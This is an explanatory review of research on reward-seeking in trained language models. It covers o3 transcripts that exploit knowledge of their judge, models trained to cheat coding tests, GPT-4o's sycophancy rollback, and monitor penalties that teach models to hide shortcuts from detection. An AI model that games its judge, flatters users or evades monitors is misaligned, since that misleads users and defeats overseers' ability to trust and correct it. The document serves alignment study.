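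In some transcripts the reasoning is explicit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the group's shorter account, describes a late version that was asked for a random odd number, saw a stray block of data indicating that even numbers would score, and answered 4. Højmark and colleagues picked such transcripts by hand, and they don't use written reasoning as a measure because a model can act on what it has learned about its judge without mentioning it.

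### How far the o3 result reaches

Højmark and colleagues tested the measurement by training three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the judge. They attribute this to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the judge.

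The second check used models that Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap from 33 points to 86, and that of Kimi K2.5, another open model, from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something more general than how to edit a test file.

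Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the o3 trend, including that later versions absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The flat gaps between the other parties are not enough to rule out better absorption. If o3 had favoured its judge from the start, better absorption would have revealed more of that preference over time, while a model indifferent between users and European law would show no gap between them however well it absorbed the documents.

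The more serious limit is that all the evidence for growth comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports no such effect in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. That result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many adjustments to the documents and training before their method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that it didn't learn from the documents.

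They also can't distinguish a model that values its judge's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as it is and carry different risks. Kenton and colleagues' terminal arrows suggest an experiment that could help, in which the model is taught that its score no longer affects anything, including its own training, and is then tested to see whether it still sides with the judge. If it did, that would show that it values approval as an end in itself.

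Other production models show weaker signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two of its Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of awareness of a judge in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the judge changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward. However, a model can notice that it is being evaluated without making a high score its aim, and still do what its user asked.

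Given the o3 evidence, Turner's second claim holds only in its stated form, that reward need not become what a model pursues. There is no sign that it did in Olmo 3, but in at least one large run the model came to depend increasingly on what it had learned about its judge. This also makes Turner's first argument more pressing, because designers may unintentionally build an agent that pursues high scores.

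### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Nobody rewards a model for thinking about its judge, so the o3 trend needs an explanation. A trait can spread because it tends to accompany reward, even if the reward ignores it. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, describes this. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The change in the share of answers with a given trait is

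change in share = covariance of trait and weight / average weight

If 20% of answers flatter the user and have an average weight of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.016 and the overall average weight is 0.52. The share of flattering answers then rises by 0.016 / 0.52, or about 3 percentage points, in one update. If no answer flatters, the covariance is zero and flattery can't spread.

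*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates the effect with a tiny policy, which is a table of probabilities. GRPO trained the policy on a reward that depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that didn't affect the reward still became more common when it correlated positively with quality, and less common when it correlated negatively. The paper then applies the Price equation to small language models.

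Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a fuller framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the group checked it on several training pipelines and models. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, the variety of the training, and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

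A simplified calculation shows why task variety could matter. Suppose a rule of thumb for one kind of task starts out 1,000 times as likely as reasoning about the judge, and each batch of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that works on it by 1.01. After 1,000 batches of that one task, the ratio hasn't changed, because both strategies got the same boosts. If the 1,000 batches are instead split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with its own rule of thumb that starts out just as likely, each rule gets 100 boosts, while reasoning about the judge gets all 1,000 and ends up nearly eight times as likely as any one rule.

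The calculation assumes that practice at reasoning about the judge on one task carries over fully to the others. It also ignores that doing what the designers intend is a general strategy too, and receives the same boosts wherever the judge rewards the intended behaviour. Variety by itself therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, and reward-seeking gains an advantage over intended behaviour only where the judge makes mistakes. Adding environments with accurate judges helps, but adding environments with flawed judges could make the problem worse.

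The hypothesis would fit the contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 if OpenAI's run was larger or more varied, but nobody has trained the same model at this scale once on narrow tasks and once on varied ones and compared the results.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Companies' own accounts of training failures cover systems that people use. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

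In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes training on several reward signals at once, with different weights. The update discussed there added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

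An invented example shows how such a balance can tip. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 4 and a flattering one 3, while user ratings give them 2 and 4:

| Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

Training reverses direction once the weight passes 0.5, even though both judges give the same scores in the two rows and the run contains no new learner. Ordinary gradient steps on the summed reward are enough to cause this, so the policy doesn't need to aim to please a judge. The rollback is therefore good evidence that a production model can move toward whatever its judges' combined scores reward, but it isn't evidence that GPT-4o was a reward-seeker in Højmark and colleagues' sense.

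It is weaker evidence that the ratings were the cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and included fresher data, among other changes. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have caused the problem. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to retrain the same model without them, and its account doesn't report doing so.

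OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. The model did well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures whether users like the new model has much the same bias as a reward built from users' ratings, and Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed for a similar reason.

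OpenAI's report can't show how common such failures are. Users had noticed GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI explained it, but outsiders may never hear of a failure that ends inside a training run. Companies decide which internal failures to publish, and some may go unnoticed even by them.

### Penalizing what a monitor detects

Developers can discourage misbehaviour during training by subtracting a penalty from the model's reward whenever a monitor flags it. The monitor's errors then enter the policy's objective, as a frozen judge's do. The model can avoid the penalty either by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports controlled experiments on models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, using a flawed reward and a monitor that made systematic errors. The penalty led models to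 exploit the reward in ways the monitor didn't detect. When the monitor's output was kept out of the reward, the models didn't learn to hide their misbehaviour.

A developer who counted only the flagged cases would overestimate what such a penalty had achieved. In a hypothetical example, a model takes 100 improper shortcuts before the penalty, and the monitor catches 90 of them. Afterwards it takes 50, and the monitor catches 30. Flagged cases have fallen by two thirds, but the total has only halved, and undetected cases have doubled from 10 to 20. As with GPT-4o, this can happen without the model intending anything, because gradient steps strengthen whatever goes unpenalized.
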